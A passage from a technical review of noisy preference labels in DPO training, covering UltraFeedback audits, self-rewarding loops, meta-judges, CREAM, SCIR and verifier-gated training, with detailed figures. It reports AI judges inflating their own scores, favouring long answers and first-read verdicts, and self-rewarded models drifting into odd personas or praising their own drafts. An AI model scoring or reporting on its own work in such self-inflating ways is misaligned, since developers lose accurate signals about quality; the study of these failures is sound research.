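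A second test used 441 business messages with human labels. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when given no earlier label, and 11.3% when given the wrong one. On messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, a planted wrong label changed 17 of the 167 verdicts that GPT-4.1 otherwise got right. A warning to ignore the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy on these messages, but a similar warning did not reduce the drop in the numerical scoring test.

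A verifier whose prompt includes its earlier "incorrect" verdict may reject a revision that has fixed the mistake. The loop would then lose a useful preference pair or send a correct answer back for another rewrite. Leaving old verdicts out of the prompt is simpler than counteracting their influence.

### Audits of UltraFeedback

Many DPO experiments use UltraFeedback, so its errors reach many models. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), the dataset's makers collected 255,864 responses by having four models from a pool of 17 answer each instruction. GPT-4 rated every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A widely used version keeps one pair per prompt. According to Sun and colleagues, it takes the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as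 the rejected one.

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted these pairs by the score of the chosen response and read some of those at the top. It found responses with the maximum score of 10 whose written critiques were highly negative, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 cases. The inconsistency was good evidence of error, because a maximum score and a highly negative critique of the same response cannot both be right. No other response can outscore a mistaken 10, so the pairing rule tends to select these wrongly scored responses as the chosen ones.

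Hugging Face's collection of curated datasets, *preference datasets for dpo*, lists repaired versions. One replaces the overall score with the average of the four ratings. Another removes prompts that overlap with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering. TruthfulQA is no longer a held-out evaluation for a model trained on those prompts, even if their labels are correct.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared several DPO datasets with a separately trained reward model, which agreed with about 75% of UltraFeedback's labels. It also cites a figure of 59% to 68% for agreement with people, and notes that GPT-4 often gave both responses the same score. None of these numbers is an error rate. If the labels are correct with probability $L$, the reward model with probability $M$, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

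$$LM + (1-L)(1-M)$$

An agreement of 75% between the labels and the reward model could mean that the labels are 81% correct and the reward model 90%, or that the labels are 92% correct and the reward model 80%. If they are both biased towards long answers, the labels could be worse than either estimate. Removing the pairs on which the reward model disagreed improved most benchmark results after training, so the disagreements probably include real errors or uninformative ties.

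Some disagreements have no correct resolution. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that reducing several ratings to one verdict forces a choice of values when helpfulness conflicts with safety. It rescores 500 UltraFeedback items to test whether the existing label reflects general quality or one of several reasonable trade-offs. If a person's label gives safety more weight than GPT-4's does, neither label is a mistake.

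### Low confidence, true ties and labels that look reversed

A judge's confidence can help locate doubtful pairs. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) compared the two across a mixture of mathematics, question answering, summarisation and dialogue in *TUR-DPO*, a method that gives uncertain pairs less weight. They first calibrated the judge on 200 examples per domain, each with two human labels.

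| Judge's confidence | Agreement with people | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 72% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 78% | 25% |
| 0.79 | 84% | 25% |
| 0.88 | 90% | 10% |

The rows cover 85% of the pairs, and average agreement across them is 79%. Confidence is clearly informative, but it is an imprecise filter. Dropping the lowest-confidence group would remove 40% of the disagreements in the table, but the judge agreed with people on 72% of the discarded pairs.

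The 72% agreement in the lowest group could reflect ties, judge errors or both. If people and the judge agree on 90% of clear pairs and, by chance, on half of all true ties, then ties make up 45% of the group. If there were no ties, the judge would have contradicted a real human preference in 28% of pairs. Several independent human labels for each pair would help to separate these cases, because people should split on a tie but mostly agree with one another when the judge is wrong. The distinction matters for methods such as PLC-DPO, which correct ties and flipped labels differently.

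TUR-DPO also uses a verifier twice, to help construct some of the pairs and to weight them. If the verifier wrongly accepts a claim, it may select the bad response and then assign it low uncertainty. When Abas and colleagues removed the verifier from pair construction, the pairs became somewhat noisier but the method kept its relative gains. When they used an independent verifier for the weights, calibration shifted slightly, and they could correct the shift. They give no figures for either check, so the results are reassuring about the overall gains but do not show how many mistakes the two uses share. They also warn that weights that depend on the model in training can create a feedback loop, and recommend watching for a rising correlation between a pair's weight and the model's confidence.

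Using a second judge to check the first raises the same question of independence. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys such methods. One method improved precision on JudgeBench by more than 15% by discarding unreliable judgements. Another study in the survey found about as much bias with meta-judging as with a single judge, apart from a modest improvement in position bias.

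Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, look for individual labels that may be reversed. If the model in training gives the recorded preference a probability $p$, and the labeller's estimated reliability is $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Two examples come from a set of model-written responses to UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, the prompt asks for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 only. Both responses begin with the correct number, 13. The rejected one adds a short explanation, while the chosen one continues with a long series of invented problems and solutions, some of them wrong. RE-PO gives this label a $w$ of 0.037. In the second, the prompt asks which phrase "his" refers to in a sentence about a man lifting a boy onto his shoulders. The rejected response is brief, while the chosen one starts with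 nearly the same phrase and then lists many unrelated sentences. RE-PO gives this label a $w$ of 0.011.

Both labels do look reversed, though neither rejected response follows its instructions perfectly. The low values of $w$ are weaker evidence than they seem. With $\eta$ at 0.9, its starting value in the main experiments, a $w$ of 0.011 means only that the model gives the recorded preference a probability of about 0.1%. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers a labeller's true reliability if the model's preference probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as reliable. Their controlled test used GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added synthetic noise, so it could not reveal a bias that GPT-4o shared. The two examples are convincing because a reader can compare the responses with the instructions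 without relying on the model's confidence.

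## Training experiments in which the model is its only judge

When a model labels its own pairs for several rounds, a bias in its labels may grow with each round. The labels may instead just be noisy, so the model learns little from them and progress stalls. The best way to tell which is happening is to have the model from each round judge the same set of responses. Most experiments instead measure the trained model's answers, which can change for other reasons.

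### Gains from two rounds of self-scored pairs

Yuan and colleagues established this method by training Llama 2 70B with DPO on pairs it had scored itself. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of DPO, and 20.4% after two. On 256 other prompts, the second-round model beat the first-round model 47.7% of the time, lost 12.5% of the time, and tied on the rest. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and again found that later models had a larger advantage over the fine-tuned baseline.

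The model also became a slightly better judge. Before the self-scored rounds, it ordered 78.7% of held-out pairs the same way people did. This rose to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Most of its skill as a judge came from earlier fine-tuning on scoring examples that agreed with human rankings, since a model without those examples reached only 65.1%. If each of the 541 evaluation examples is a single response, they form roughly 500 pairs, so the gain of three percentage points over the two self-scored rounds is about 15 pairs.

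Without the scoring examples, the gains were far smaller. The model did not always follow the scoring format, and its scores tended to converge on 4, so most prompts produced no usable pair. The two rounds had 541 and 429 pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. Training on rejected responses also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues dropped DPO and fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, the result was no better than the baseline (29% wins against 30%).

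The model also had an outside judge, Claude 2, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the model's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. This check could not correct bad labels, but it could end a round before they did much damage.

Results on standard benchmarks were less favourable. Over the two self-scored rounds, seven of nine scores fell:

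| Benchmark | Before self-scored pairs | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 57.5% | 53.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 69.3% | 69.4% |

Yuan and colleagues say performance was roughly maintained, and note that the training prompts were largely unrelated to these tests. Several of the tests also score the probability the model gives each option instead of a written answer. The drop can't be attributed to self-scoring, because RLHF with human labels can also lower benchmark scores and this experiment had no comparison run with outside labels. The win rate on AlpacaEval's mathematics and logic prompts did not improve either. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a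 model make better use of what it already knows, which fits the earlier account of sharpening.

### Longer answers and misleading win rates

The average answer on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 characters before the self-scored rounds to 1,552 after the first and 2,552 after the second. Judges tend to favour long answers, so some of the rise in win rate may reflect length, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

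Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeated the loop with a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They reported the raw win rate and AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 16.1% | 26.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
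| Length-controlled win rate | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Average length in characters | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

After the first round, the raw win rate kept rising, but the length-controlled win rate fell almost back to its starting value. Someone who looked only at the raw rate would think the loop had been working throughout.

Answers can keep getting longer even if the judge's preference for length stays the same. If each round of DPO makes answers 25% longer, they will be almost twice as long after three rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's longer answers. In the Mistral run, length grew by 24%, 28% and 17%, which looks more like a steady bias than a growing one. In the Llama 2 run, it grew by 42% and then 64%, but the second round also had 75% more pairs. Neither group measured how strongly the judge favoured length after each round, so although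 the lengths show that a bias affected the model's answers, we cannot tell whether that bias grew.

A simple change in how pairs are chosen can stop most of this growth. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) treats all responses scoring near the top of a prompt's range as equally good and uses the shortest as the chosen response. The rejected response is the longest of those near the bottom. In the train example, the self-scores were 4.3 for A (clear working, wrong answer), 4.0 for B (one short correct sentence), 3.7 for C and 2.0 for D. If "near the top" means within 40% of the range from the top score, A, B and C all qualify, and B is chosen because it is the shortest. At 10%, only A qualifies. The 40% setting selects the correct answer here only because that answer is short, and it would also select a short wrong answer with the same score.

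With this rule, four rounds of ordinary self-scoring on Llama-3-8B-Instruct increased the average length only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 25.5% to 35.5%, so self-scoring can produce gains that do not come from length. The fourth round added only 0.6 points.

Repeating the fourth round with different settings showed how much answer length affects the raw win rate. Widening the range from 0 to 30% shortened answers from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The raw win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled rate rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.8%.

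### Training the judge as well

In the original loop, DPO trains the model only to answer, and its judging changes as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives the same model a third role, the meta-judge, which evaluates the judge's verdicts. The judge scores each response 11 times with written reasons. For each prompt, the method selects the response whose scores varied most, and the meta-judge compares the verdicts on that response two at a time, picking the one that follows the rubric more accurately. A chess-style rating system turns these comparisons into a ranking, and the best and worst verdicts become a preference pair for DPO. The researchers trained the judge this way for the first two of four rounds, then trained the model only to answer.

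After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 39.4% with judge training and 35.5% without it. About 10 of the 14 points of improvement therefore came from ordinary self-scoring with the length rule. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, the scores were 29.1% with judge training and 27.3% without it, each plus or minus about two points.

The evidence that the judge improved is mixed. In one test, the trained judge and an ordinary one each picked the best and worst of seven responses, and GPT-4 compared the two responses picked. After two rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the trained judge on 61.6% of pairs and with the ordinary one on 54.9%. After four rounds, it agreed with both on 64.5%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. Judge training may have helped mainly by supplying better pairs in the early rounds.

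It also produced the clearest measured case of a self-reinforcing bias. When two verdicts gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It is hard to believe that the higher score was nearly always more accurate. When the scores were equal, the meta-judge's preference for the verdict it read first rose from 48% to 88%, even though the method presents each pair in both orders and gives less weight to wins in the favoured position.

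Training can directly reinforce the first of these biases. If the judge gives response A a 4 on one attempt and a 5 on another, and the meta-judge prefers the 5, DPO makes the judge more likely to give a 5 next time. The judge and the meta-judge are the same model, so training affects both. The researchers measured the result by having successive judges score responses from the original Llama model. The average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of judge training. Because the model that wrote the responses had not changed, the increase came from the judge.

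The answers still improved while this was happening. A uniform rise in scores doesn't change the difference between the two responses in a preference pair. The harm comes when scores cluster near the maximum, because the judge can then no longer separate good responses from better ones. The trained judge partly avoided this by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric calls for whole points. Even so, the researchers report that saturated scores made it less able to tell responses apart, and that position bias limited further improvement in the third round.

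### Rankings that change between rounds

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested self-scoring on tasks with known answers, so its results do not depend on another judge's preferences. The researchers started with Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of about 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on about 3,400 human-written examples, and ran two rounds of DPO. The model wrote five responses to each prompt and ranked them by implicit reward rather than with a judging prompt. Most prompts came from the training sets of four multiple-choice benchmarks and GSM8K, and the researchers measured accuracy on the matching test sets.

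CREAM, a modified training loop, ranks the same five responses to each prompt twice, once with the current model and once with the model from the previous round. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of the ten possible pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The current model's best and worst responses form the training pair. The loss has the same form as conservative DPO, with a weight of $C$ on the current model's order and $1-C$ on the opposite order. If the two models agree on eight of the ten pairs on average, $C$ is 0.8, and the loss is lowest when the model prefers the chosen response with a probability of 80%, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing that probability towards 100%.

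The figures below are average accuracies over the five tasks, in per cent. Before DPO, Llama-2 scored 49.4 and Llama-3 scored 80.2.

| Source of the labels | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own ranking | 48.0 | 40.1 | 81.0 | 80.7 |
| Own ranking, with an added penalty on change | 48.4 | 48.1 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Own ranking, softened by a fixed amount | 48.2 | 50.0 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
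| CREAM | 48.8 | 50.5 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| External reward model and task labels | 58.9 | 59.4 | 83.1 | 82.1 |

Llama-2 lost more than nine points after two rounds of training on its own unmodified rankings. Its score on the ARC-Easy benchmark fell from 60.4% to 46.6%. A 13B version of Llama-2 also dropped, from 55.4% to 49.3%, so the problem was not confined to one small model. Exact-match scoring may exaggerate some of these losses, because it can count a right answer in the wrong format as an error.

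Llama-3 seems much more robust in the table only because the table ends at two rounds. When Wang and colleagues continued training, its accuracy fell to 79.3% after three rounds, 75.6% after four and 68.6% after five. CREAM's accuracy peaked at 83.7% after three rounds and was still 82.7% after five.

The external control used the same starting models, kinds of prompt and training method, and the model still wrote its own responses, but an outside reward model ranked them with help from the correct answers. Llama-2 then gained ten points instead of losing nine. The labels were therefore responsible for the fall, since DPO on a model's own outputs was not enough to cause it. The control doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the independent labeller and how much from the correct answers, because it used both. Its prompts also came from the tested tasks, so it was partly ordinary supervised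 training for the test. Even with these labels, Llama-3's GSM8K score fell from 80.8% to 76.0% in the second round.

Another comparison separates the benefit of knowing that labels are doubtful from the benefit of having better labels. Wang and colleagues let the external labeller set only the consistency rate, while the model still chose the pairs. After one round, Llama-2 averaged 50.2%, slightly above the 48.8% with ordinary CREAM but far below the 58.9% when the external labeller chose the pairs. For Llama-3, using the external labeller's consistency rate made almost no difference.

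CREAM's gains are also weaker evidence for consistency checks than they appear, because much of the benefit seems to come from limiting how strongly the model learns from any of its labels, as in the earlier tests of PLC-DPO. Softening every label by a fixed amount, with no comparison between rounds, took Llama-2 to 50.0%, compared with 40.1% for the plain loop and 50.5% for CREAM. The researchers chose the amount by searching over several values. If inconsistent rankings identified bad labels, softening each prompt's label by its own consistency rate should work better than using the average rate. For Llama-3 it worked worse, with 82.2% after two rounds against 83.4%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the noise in estimating a rate from a single prompt.

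The unmodified loop's rankings changed greatly between rounds. The Llama-3 model after one round picked the same best and worst responses as the model before it on only 3% of prompts. Two random rankings of five responses would agree on both 5% of the time ($\frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{4}$), so the two models agreed about as often as chance would predict. Agreement rose to 12% for the next pair of models. With CREAM, agreement was 19% for the first pair and 59% for the second, but a method that changes the model less each round should be more consistent whether or not its labels are right.

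This pattern suggests noise more than a growing bias. A judge whose bias towards one kind of response grew each round would have picked many of the same winners. The overall consistency rate was 0.39, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so if anything the second ranking tended to reverse the first. This is odd, because training on the first model's rankings should have brought the second model's rankings closer to them.

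Wang and colleagues report two consistency rates for CREAM's first round, 0.73 and 0.39, and call the lower one acceptable. But at 0.39 the loss gives a weight of 0.61 to the opposite order, so training would on balance favour the response that the model ranked last. If 0.39 is right, the first round's gain on Llama-3 could not have come from the model ranking responses correctly.

### Two rewards that disagree

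Zhou and colleagues compared Mistral-7B's verdicts as a judge with its implicit rewards, on pairs from a self-scoring loop. The two scores disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about the rate expected by chance. This held for both new pairs and pairs the model had already trained on.

The agreement formula applied earlier to UltraFeedback's labels implies that two scores with independent errors disagree on half of all pairs only if at least one of them is right exactly half the time. The Mistral-7B judge's measured accuracy fits this explanation, since it was right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a clear preference.

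As the theory of random label errors suggests, this model learned little from its own verdicts. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.6%, then fell back to 10.7% by the third round. The same loop with implicit rewards as labels reached 14.2%. Implicit rewards worked better here than they did for Llama-2 in the CREAM experiment, but Zhou and colleagues used half the learning rate and tested mainly open-ended conversation. Self-scoring does not inevitably reduce accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, which barely changed for their models. They attributed this to small updates and unrelated training prompts.

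The stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct was right about 60% of the time as a judge. When its two scores agreed, they were right more often than either score was overall, but the accuracy of the agreed scores gradually declined from round to round. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment the judge had improved slightly with each round, so whether a judge gets better or worse depends on the model and the setup. A decline in accuracy means the labels are getting worse, but it does not identify a particular bias.

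The proposed remedy, SCIR, asks for both scores throughout training. DPO uses only the pairs on which they currently agree, and a second loss trains each score to match the other when that other score is confident. The judge's verdict is an average over two wordings of the prompt and both orders of the responses, and later rounds penalise length. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rates were as follows:

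| Labels | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Own judge | 10.7% | 24.0% |
| Own implicit reward | 14.2% | – |
| External reward model | 15.9% | – |
| SCIR | 24.9% | 35.0% |

Training two scores to agree could give them the same mistakes. The RewardBench results are evidence against this, because the labels the two scores agreed on became more accurate with SCIR on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's answers still grew from 1,576 to 2,161 characters despite the length penalty.

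SCIR beat the external reward model, even though outside labels helped Llama-2 so much in the CREAM experiment. The external labeller in that experiment had the correct answers, while the one used by Zhou and colleagues had only its own training, which may have fitted Mistral's responses poorly. SCIR also updates its labels during training, while the other methods fix them at the start of each round, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels' source. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reported a similar result with an external 34B reward model, whose labels gave a win rate of 24.6% in the first round, against 27.9% with the model's own labels. The researchers suspected that the larger model had a length bias. A separate labeller helps only if it judges the responses of the model being trained more accurately than that model does.

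### How far the evidence supports a growing bias

Only the meta-judge results track named biases in the judge from round to round, and they cover one 8B model and two rounds of judge training. Evidence from reinforcement learning makes the mechanism more plausible for wrong answers too. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes models that are confidently wrong, reward their own mistakes too highly and so become more likely to repeat them. It attributes this to noisy rewards, rewards that depend too closely on the model's own predictions, and a tendency to over-reward wrong answers more than under-reward right ones.

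*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports quick gains in mathematics when a model uses agreement among its own answers as the reward. These gains at first rivalled those from training on the correct answers, but the self-generated reward limited the method. Early improvement is therefore poor evidence that a loop will stay sound, as the five-round Llama-3 run also showed. Both studies used reinforcement learning, which updates the rewards as training proceeds, so we cannot infer from them how quickly the same problem would develop with DPO's fixed pairs.

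Models trained on their own scores can also turn out differently by chance. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the small open model Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong ran this training 60 times, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the reward. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models differed. One identified itself as the "Guardian Angel of China", some claimed to have feelings, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or praised their own drafts as worthy of full marks.

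Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings harder to interpret. The prompts were mostly about the model itself, and the reward had no rubric, so the runs had more room to drift than a loop that scores answers to ordinary requests. But the experiment shows the value of repeated runs. In their results tables, Yuan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues give one figure per round of their DPO loops, with no spread across random seeds. Llama-2's nine-point fall is probably too large to be due to chance in a single run, particularly as the 13B model also fell, but chance could explain a difference of one or two points between methods.

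## Training experiments with a verifier in the loop

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, Llama-2 gained ten points with outside labels instead of losing nine, but the labeller had access to the correct answers. Developers often want a verifier because they lack those answers. The remaining gain depends on whether the model checks its own work, a second model checks it, or a program compares each response with a known answer.

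### A model that checks its own answers

Qi and colleagues trained models on Knights and Knaves puzzles with two or three characters and tested them on new puzzles with two to eight. Each model wrote eight answers to a puzzle and judged each answer 16 times, and a vote over those verdicts determined the preference pairs. In a control, the oracle supplied the verdicts instead. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved after one round of DPO, with the worst and best results where Qi and colleagues tried four voting thresholds.

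| Model | Before training | Own votes | Own revisions | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 5.6 to 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 38.4 to 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 47.5 to 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 |

For the 4B model, voting achieved 62% of the oracle's gain. It also raised accuracy on puzzles with six to eight characters, which are much harder than the training puzzles, from 10.3% to 17.5%, compared with 21.4% for the oracle.

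The 1B model lost accuracy at three of the four thresholds, including the usual setting of 0.6. In a test with 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it had accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It improved slightly at 0.8, but a developer without the correct answers could not have known to choose that threshold.

With revision pairs, in which a rewrite turns a failing answer into a passing one, the 12B model scored 52.8%, close to the oracle's 53.6%. On the hardest puzzles it scored 27.5% against the oracle's 27.0%. Qi and colleagues describe the overall result as 98.5% of oracle performance. Measured by improvement, the model gained 5.3 points to the oracle's 6.1, or 87%. Both percentages are high, but the oracle's gain was also smaller for this model than for the 4B one.

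Qwen2.5-7B achieved only 16% of the oracle's gain despite being larger than Gemma 3 4B, so size alone does not predict success. Qwen started with much lower accuracy, and Qi and colleagues suggest that a model needs to solve about 30% of the puzzles before its verdicts are useful. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because their standard deviations come from sampling test answers with four random seeds and they do not report repeated training runs.

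### More rounds of self-checking

Further rounds added less. A second round on the same puzzles brought Gemma 3 4B to 43.3% and a third to 44.1%, each the best result from four thresholds. The other three thresholds in the third round gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, all below the best second-round result, so the third round may have added nothing.

Three rounds of self-checking still scored below the 46.6% reached after one round with the oracle. Comparing equal numbers of rounds is fairer. When the second round used harder puzzles, with four or five characters, two rounds of self-checking reached 44.8% and two rounds with the oracle reached 53.3%. That gap of 8.5 points was wider than the 5.9 points after one round. Qi and colleagues put the usual gap at 8 to 13 points, but the upper end compares one round of self-checking with two rounds with the oracle.

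The gains shrank even though the verifier improved. In the balanced test, the share of correct answers among those Gemma 3 4B passed rose from 55% to 78% after one round. The test used training puzzles, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The gains may have shrunk because the model's own checks tended to miss the remaining mistakes.

The results also fit the earlier account of sharpening. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and Pass@32 is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples is right. Over three rounds, Pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while Pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, Pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and Pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. The model became more likely to give answers it could already find but could solve hardly any new problems. Qi and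 colleagues do not report Pass@32 for the oracle-trained model, so it is unclear from this test alone whether better labels would have changed this result.

Self-checking helped much less with open-ended mathematics. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and science questions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and by 2.9 on word problems with tables, but fell by 0.2 on GSM8K. Increasing the data to 40,000 samples slightly lowered performance on two of the tests.

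They suggest that the model could not reliably tell plausible but flawed arguments from correct ones. Their audit complicates this explanation. Gemma agreed with a stronger model, which had the answers, on 81% to 89% of verdicts for 60 MATH problems, but on only 53% to 60% for the puzzles. However, Gemma already solved about three quarters of the MATH500 problems, so a verifier that passed everything could have scored nearly as well, and training had less room to help. The training prompts also covered many kinds of problem, while the puzzles were all of one kind.

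### A verifier that helps on one task and harms on another

A larger, separate verifier avoids some of these weaknesses, but success on one task does not guarantee success on another. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Jianzhe Lin of Meta trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that handles images and text, on pairs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, rose by 9.6 points on the 500 training prompts and by 8.0 points on 300 held-out questions.

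Lin then used the same recipe on MMMU, which has university-level questions with images, across 30 subjects. With the same verifier, the same learner gained 3.8 points on the training prompts but lost 0.8 on 200 held-out questions. Across six combinations of three learners and two verifiers, the average change was +3.52 points on training prompts and −1.42 on held-out questions. Lin calls this silent negative transfer, because a developer who tested only on the training prompts would see an improvement while performance on new questions fell.

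Results on the training prompts can be misleading even if the learner never sees the true answers. The learner writes responses to those prompts, the verifier ranks them, and DPO trains the learner to favour the higher-ranked ones. The learner may therefore pick up which answer suits a particular question without getting better at other questions.

### Gradient fidelity and transferability

An update can fail on new questions because the verifier's labels are wrong, or because even correct labels teach something specific to the training prompts. Lin separates these causes by comparing three gradients. Let $g_V$ be the update direction from the verifier's pairs, $g_P^*$ the direction from correctly labelled pairs on the same prompts, and $g_Q^*$ the direction from correctly labelled pairs on held-out prompts. Then

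$$F = \cos(g_V, g_P^*), \qquad T = \cos(g_P^*, g_Q^*)$$

where $F$ is gradient fidelity and $T$ is gradient transferability. A value of 1 means that two directions agree, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed.

Suppose correct labels on the training prompts would move the model due north, and the best direction for held-out questions is 60° east of north. If the verifier's mistakes turn the update 40° to the east, it ends up only 20° from the held-out direction, and the mistakes have helped by luck. If they turn it 40° to the west, it ends up 100° away, and a small step makes the model slightly worse on held-out questions. The two angles can therefore partly cancel or add up. Only when their sum is below 90° is a small step certain to help:

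$$\arccos F + \arccos T < 90^\circ$$

If the sum is larger, the test is inconclusive.

Lin measured all three directions at the start of training in two cases. The MathVista case is the 4B learner with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the MMMU case is the 8B learner with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Gated" means that training used only pairs whose chosen response had a high verifier score.

| Pairs | Fidelity | Transferability | Sum of angles | Cosine with held-out direction |
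|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, all | 0.76 | 0.78 | 79° | 0.61 |
| MathVista, gated | 0.86 | 0.78 | 69° | 0.70 |
| MMMU, all | 0.38 | 0.31 | 140° | −0.13 |
| MMMU, gated | 0.66 | 0.31 | 121° | 0.22 |

On MMMU, the training direction transferred weakly even without the verifier's errors, and those errors made it point slightly away from held-out improvement. By the end of training on all pairs, fidelity had fallen to 0.24 and the cosine with the held-out direction had fallen to −0.22.

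The two cases differ in learner, verifier and task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the task. With the 4B learner and Gemini 3.1 Pro held fixed, fidelity was 0.76 on MathVista and 0.29 on MMMU, so the verifier's guidance to this learner was much less faithful on MMMU.

These measurements help explain a failure, but developers can't easily use them to prevent one. The measurements require true labels for both the training and the held-out prompts, and a developer with those labels could simply test the trained model. They are also only loosely related to accuracy. In the gated MMMU case, the update pointed towards held-out improvement, but accuracy fell from 53.3% before training to 51.0% after.

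### What the confidence gate recovers

With a threshold of 0.9, the confidence gate raised the average held-out result on MMMU from −1.42 points to +0.98. It outperformed training on all pairs in each of the six combinations. For the 4B learner with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of reversed pairs fell from 12.0% to 4.6%.

Lin also compared the gate with other remedies for noisy labels, using that learner and verifier and three training seeds.

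| Training method | Held-out accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|
| No training | 51.4% |
| DPO on all pairs | 50.5% |
| DPO on all pairs, true labels | 51.2% |
| Robust DPO | 52.0% |
| DPO weighted by the chosen response's score | 52.4% |
| DPO with thresholds on both responses | 52.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the gated chosen responses | 53.1% |
| DPO on gated pairs | 54.0% |
| DPO on the gated prompts, true labels | 54.8% |

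Robust DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random label flips, recovered less than half as much as the gate did. That fits the earlier analysis, in which the correction restored the strength of the learned preference but not its direction.

The results with true labels suggest that the gate helps mainly by selecting prompts. When all labels were true, training only on the gated prompts raised accuracy from 51.2% to 54.8%. On those prompts, replacing the verifier's labels with true ones added only 0.8 points. The gate tends to keep prompts that the learner has answered correctly at least once, and the learner may learn more from them.

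Even with true labels, the gains across the six combinations were 6.67 points on the training prompts but only 0.80 on held-out questions. The verifier's mistakes account for the further drop from +0.80 to −1.42, but most of the difference between training and held-out results would have occurred with a perfect verifier. Having only 700 training prompts for 30 subjects may partly explain the poor transfer.

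These held-out differences are small for a test of 200 questions. A drop of 1.42 points is about three questions. If two models give different results on 30 of the 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. Four of the six combinations were also trained with only one seed. Training on all pairs lowered accuracy in four combinations and raised it in two. One combination's fall of 4.9 points accounts for more than half of the net loss.

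The evidence for the gate is somewhat stronger, because gated training beat ungated training in all six combinations. Lin calculates a 3.1% probability of that happening by chance, but the calculation treats the combinations as independent, although they share test questions, learners and verifiers. A separate experiment on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, showed the same pattern. Training on all pairs gained 5.1 points on the training prompts but lost 1.2 on 300 held-out questions, while gated training gained 2.3 on the held-out questions. The data strongly support the claim that gains on training prompts can fail to transfer, but give weaker support to the claim that ungated training does harm on MMMU.

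### Fewer errors without saying less

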